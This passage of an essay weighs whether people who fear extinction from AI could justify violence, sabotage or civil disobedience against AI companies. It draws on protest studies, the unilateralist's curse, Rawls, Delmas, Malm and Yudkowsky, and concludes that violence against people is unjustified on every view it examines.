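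Experiments suggest that violence may achieve nothing. A comment on Yudkowsky's post on the forum LessWrong summarises a 2021 meta-analysis by Orazani and colleagues of studies in which people read news stories about protests. Stories about non-violent protest increased support for the cause by a quarter of a standard deviation, while stories about violent protest lowered it by 0.04 standard deviations, a change too small to distinguish from zero.

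Another commenter objects that such studies miss ways that violence succeeds, because violent groups can frighten people out of criticising them and the winners of a revolution write its history. The American revolutionaries took up arms and won. Yudkowsky had written that non-violent movements do better especially in states with a functioning police force, and another reader pointed out that early modern revolutions took place without one. An isolated attacker in a country with a working police force has no army, territory or prospect of taking power, so his violence could work only by frightening or persuading people.

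The attack on Altman's home gives some idea of how the public responds to such an act. Nobody was hurt. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Silicon Valley figures, critics of the industry and law enforcement all called for a less divisive debate about AI. Holly Elmore, who leads PauseAI's American branch, was travelling to Washington to prepare a peaceful demonstration and meet members of Congress. When she landed, she faced questions about the attacker, according to Fortune's *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026). He had joined PauseAI's public chat server two years earlier and posted 34 messages.

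### Fifty people with the same fear

Someone may read all this and still conclude that their own case is different. The problem is that many other people could conclude the same about theirs.

Suppose that 50 people have the same information about AI, and that a certain drastic act would in fact do harm. Each is careful and independently has only a 5% chance of wrongly deciding to do it. The chance that all 50 decide correctly is 0.95 to the 50th power, or about 8%, so there is about a 92% chance that at least one acts. If each person had only a 1% chance of error, that chance would still be about 40%.

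In a 2016 paper, Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described the unilateralist's curse, which can affect a group even when all its members are well-meaning and fairly accurate, because the member most optimistic about an action may take it alone. They recommend a "principle of conformity", under which people in this position become less willing to act alone. Members can follow it by discussing the decision with the others, allowing for the likelihood that they are the most optimistic, or leaving the decision to the group or an institution.

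The calculation assumes that people make mistakes independently, but people who worry about AI tend to read the same writers, so their errors will often coincide. If all 50 reasoned identically, the chance that anyone acts wrongly would fall to 5%, but any mistake would lead all 50 to act at once.

The restraint of others who considered the act is also evidence about whether it is right. Suppose each person in the group would favour the act 60% of the time if it were right and 5% of the time if it were wrong. If one of them favours it, his own judgment multiplies the odds that it is right by 12. Each person who weighed the same evidence and decided against it multiplies those odds by 0.4 ÷ 0.95, or about 0.42. Three such people bring the odds slightly below where they stood before he counted his own judgment.

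Someone who favours drastic action might answer that others agree with him but are afraid of prison. Some may be, and their restraint is then weaker evidence against such action. But the 1,100 employees who signed the July letter on slowing AI development know the technology better than most people and cared enough to criticise their own industry in public, and they asked the government to act.

A rule of conformity need not silence people who are right before everyone else, because someone who publishes an unpopular argument leaves the decision with other people, who can reject it. The curse matters most when one person's decision settles the matter and nobody can reverse it. A chain on a door is fairly easy to remove, which is one reason to judge Kaufmyn's mistake, if it was one, much less harshly than an act that injures somebody.

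### Predictions that failed and warnings that were right

Past predictions give anyone who is certain of a coming catastrophe some reason for doubt. In 1960 the novelist and physicist C. P. Snow told American scientists it was a certainty that some nuclear bombs would go off within ten years if the arms race continued. Paul Ehrlich's *The Population Bomb* (1968) predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s, whatever anyone did. Famines killed far fewer people in that decade, partly because harvests grew quickly.

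The researcher Ben Garfinkel pointed out in 2022 that Yudkowsky had himself made a failed forecast. At about age 20, Yudkowsky expected nanotechnology to arrive by 2010 and to wipe out humanity by default.

Acting on a mistaken forecast can do great harm. Fear of overpopulation helped persuade India's government to sterilise more than eight million people in 1976 and 1977, many of them under pressure. Even a government with ministers and a civil service can make this kind of error.

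Other warnings were correct. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that gases used in aerosol cans and refrigerators would damage the ozone layer. Manufacturers disputed the warning for years. British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, and governments agreed to limit the gases in 1987. In January 1986, engineers advised against launching the space shuttle *Challenger* in cold weather because its rubber seals might fail. Their managers overruled them, and seven astronauts died the next day.

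Counting failed predictions of extinction is also a problem because nobody could ever look back on a correct one. Every such prediction on record is bound to have failed, whether the people who made it were foolish or lucky. This defence doesn't apply to predictions of smaller disasters, such as Ehrlich's famines, which people could have survived to confirm.

A predicted disaster may also fail to happen because people listened to the warning. Governments signed treaties on nuclear testing and the spread of nuclear weapons in the decade after Snow's speech, and these may be part of the reason his prediction was wrong.

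So the record can't settle whether the fears about AI are justified, but it is a better guide to what people who were right needed to do. Molina and Rowland published their results, testified and argued for bans. The *Challenger* engineers knew which part might fail, in what weather and on what morning. Almost nobody has identified a threat that specific in AI. If one of the engineers had broken a confidentiality rule to alert the press the night before the launch, few people would blame him now.

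### Open disobedience, secret disobedience and sabotage

Views on who may act on such a judgement range from a strict duty to obey the law to a defence of sabotage. PauseAI US takes the strict position, and its volunteers sign an agreement to be non-violent and follow the law. Citizens disagree about how dangerous AI is, and the law lets them settle what to do without anyone imposing an answer. Someone who breaks the law gives her own estimate more weight than other people's. A small movement that needs the trust of legislators from both parties also has practical reasons to obey the law.

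John Rawls gave the best-known defence of going further in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He defined civil disobedience as "a public, nonviolent, conscientious yet political act contrary to law", usually meant to change a law or policy. People who commit it act openly and accept the legal consequences, which shows that they respect the law in general. Rawls thought it could be justified in a nearly just society if the injustice was serious and clear, and if normal appeals to the majority had been made in good faith and had failed. He added that groups with equally good claims should coordinate, because respect for the law could suffer if they all disobeyed at once.

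Rawls thought each person has to decide for herself whether these conditions hold, and is responsible for deciding well. But he also thought the final court of appeal is the electorate. The protester breaks a law to ask her fellow citizens to reconsider, and they can still refuse.

Kaufmyn's protest fits much of this, since she acted under her own name and went to jail. But the wrong she protested fits less well with the kind Rawls had in mind. He mostly limited civil disobedience to violations of basic liberties and equal opportunity, which citizens can recognise by principles they already share. He thought violations of economic justice were usually too hard to verify. Almost everyone agrees that killing all of humanity would be unjust, but they disagree about whether it will happen. That is harder to verify than most economic questions, so Rawls's conditions would not clearly cover an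 AI protester until the evidence became much more widely accepted.

Candice Delmas argues in *A Duty to Resist* (2018) that Rawls and his followers ask too much of people who face injustice. Those who hid fugitive slaves had to act secretly, and turning themselves in would have betrayed the people they were helping. Delmas thinks the duties that are supposed to make people obey the law, including the duty to rescue people in danger, can also justify such *uncivil* disobedience and sometimes require it. These acts can be covert, evasive, offensive or even violent, but in her view the people who commit them must respect others' basic interests, especially in life and bodily safety.

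Her argument is a good defence of leaking. An AI company's employee who secretly gave a regulator a damning safety report would break the law or a contract without hurting anyone, and would help the regulator judge the danger. The argument gives much less support to secret acts that take the decision away from other people. A person who shelters a fugitive also knows exactly whom she is rescuing and from what, while someone acting against a speculative AI catastrophe does not.

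In *How to Blow Up a Pipeline* (2021), Andreas Malm argues that climate activists are wrong to think earlier movements won because they were strictly non-violent. British suffragettes smashed windows and burned buildings, and the African National Congress in South Africa turned to sabotage after decades of peaceful protest. Malm accepts that destroying property is a kind of violence but thinks it is very different from hurting people, which he rejects. He wants activists to damage machines that emit carbon dioxide until companies stop investing in new ones or governments ban them.

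Malm's argument depends on features of fossil fuels that AI lacks. Emissions add up, so shutting down a machine that burns fossil fuel reduces the damage, as Arridge also assumes in his defence of sabotage. When an AI facility is damaged, its customers go elsewhere, and companies already want more chips than Nvidia, the largest maker, can supply. Sabotage would have the effect Malm wants only if it frightened investors away from the whole industry, in every country. Data centres also run other people's services, possibly including hospitals and emergency lines, so a saboteur could not be sure of destroying only property.

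### Force by states and force by private people

Campaigners who fear extinction from AI have repeatedly condemned private violence. In November 2025 OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices after a report that someone previously associated with Stop AI had threatened its employees. Stop AI said it knew of no specific threat but had alerted security staff at the major AI companies, according to *OpenAI locks down San Francisco offices*. PauseAI US said it "categorically" condemned violence and threats. *You can't trust violence*, a post on LessWrong, describes separate phone calls warning the companies about the same man.

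Yudkowsky's position attracts the most suspicion because he wrote in *Time* in 2023 that governments should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He was proposing a treaty under which governments would gather the specialised chips used for advanced AI into a limited number of internationally supervised data centres. If a country secretly built its own data centre, the others would warn it, negotiate and, as a last resort, destroy the building with conventional weapons.

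Yudkowsky separates state force from private violence by asking whether people can foresee the force and avoid it. The state will use force against someone who refuses to pay taxes and then resists arrest, but anyone can avoid that by paying. People can't reliably avoid a private attacker when they don't know his rules. Yudkowsky wants Altman to have nothing to fear except the laws of his country, state, county and city, and wants one of those laws to forbid building superintelligence.

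A treaty could cover every company at once, which no individual could do. Yudkowsky writes that people who feared nuclear war in 1945 worked for agreements to limit the spread of nuclear weapons. They did not attack the owners of uranium mines, because that would not have stopped other countries from making bombs. He also thinks that people taunt AI safety campaigners for not being violent because violence would help the campaigners' opponents.

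One commenter answers that lawful force can be unpredictable and private force can be orderly. In the English Civil War, Parliament claimed to be enforcing rules that the king had broken. This is a fair objection to distinguishing the two kinds of force only by who holds office, but it doesn't help a lone attacker, who enforces no rule that anyone else has agreed to.

International law is a bigger problem for the treaty. An unsupervised data centre is not an armed attack, and the closest precedent is probably the Osirak bombing, which the Security Council condemned. Countries that signed the treaty could consent to enforcement in advance, but Yudkowsky's own example is North Korea, which might never sign. The Security Council can authorise force against a threat to peace without waiting for an attack, though any of its five permanent members can veto that. The need for so many governments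 to agree is a serious obstacle to the plan, but it also protects against the unilateralist's curse, because one government's mistake would not be enough to trigger the use of force.

Another commenter points out that agreements on nuclear weapons came only after Hiroshima, and suggests governments may need a comparable disaster before they act on AI. Someone else asks what people should do if the law refuses to act at all. Yudkowsky would reply to both that private violence still wouldn't work. That argument unsettled some readers, because it could suggest that murder would be acceptable if it were effective. He denied this and pointed to his older essay *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)*, which argues that people deceive themselves so easily that anyone who concludes he must do something terrible for the greater good should distrust the conclusion.

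### Why violence against people fails on every view

Writers such as Ferzan and Steinhoff hold that defensive force requires an imminent attack. Nobody at an AI company is attacking anyone or visibly about to, so on this view there is nothing to defend against. Steinhoff's separate justification for force against planned murders requires a careful search for milder options, and in the case of AI there are many.

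Robinson, Allhoff and Alexander would drop the imminence requirement but keep the requirement that force be necessary. Hurting one executive or engineer would not avert the catastrophe if other people continued the work, and someone who can turn to courts, regulators and legislators still has alternatives to force. Alexander would also ask for strong evidence that the target was culpable. Without that evidence, the attacker would need the much more demanding lesser-evil justification.

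Expected-value reasoning leads to the same conclusion. If other companies would soon take over the work, violence might barely reduce the risk. It would raise the risk if it made governments less willing to listen to people who fear AI, and in that case, as in the dam example, larger stakes make the act worse.

Rawls defines civil disobedience as nonviolent. Delmas's limits on resistance protect life and bodily safety, and Malm defends only attacks on property. Yudkowsky rejects any force outside the law.

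These conclusions depend partly on facts:

- nobody is about to take a specific, known step that will cause a catastrophe;
- if one person or company stopped, others would continue the work;
- governments and courts still have time to act;
- violence would not make them more likely to act, and may make them less likely;
- most developers do not believe that they are imposing an unjustifiable risk.

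The evidence is stronger for some of them than for others. The third could weaken within a year, and the studies of protest support the fourth only indirectly, since none measured the effect of an attack on one person. The second is the most secure, because it depends on how many organisations are building AI and not on a forecast.

A person who showed that Congress had failed would have disproved only the third claim. On the views that drop the imminence requirement, violence would still be justified only if it actually averted the harm, its target was liable to it, and no less harmful means would succeed. On the strict view, violence would still be wrong unless somebody was attacking. For anyone who thinks that people have a right not to be killed for what others might later do, the killing would be wrong even if it worked.
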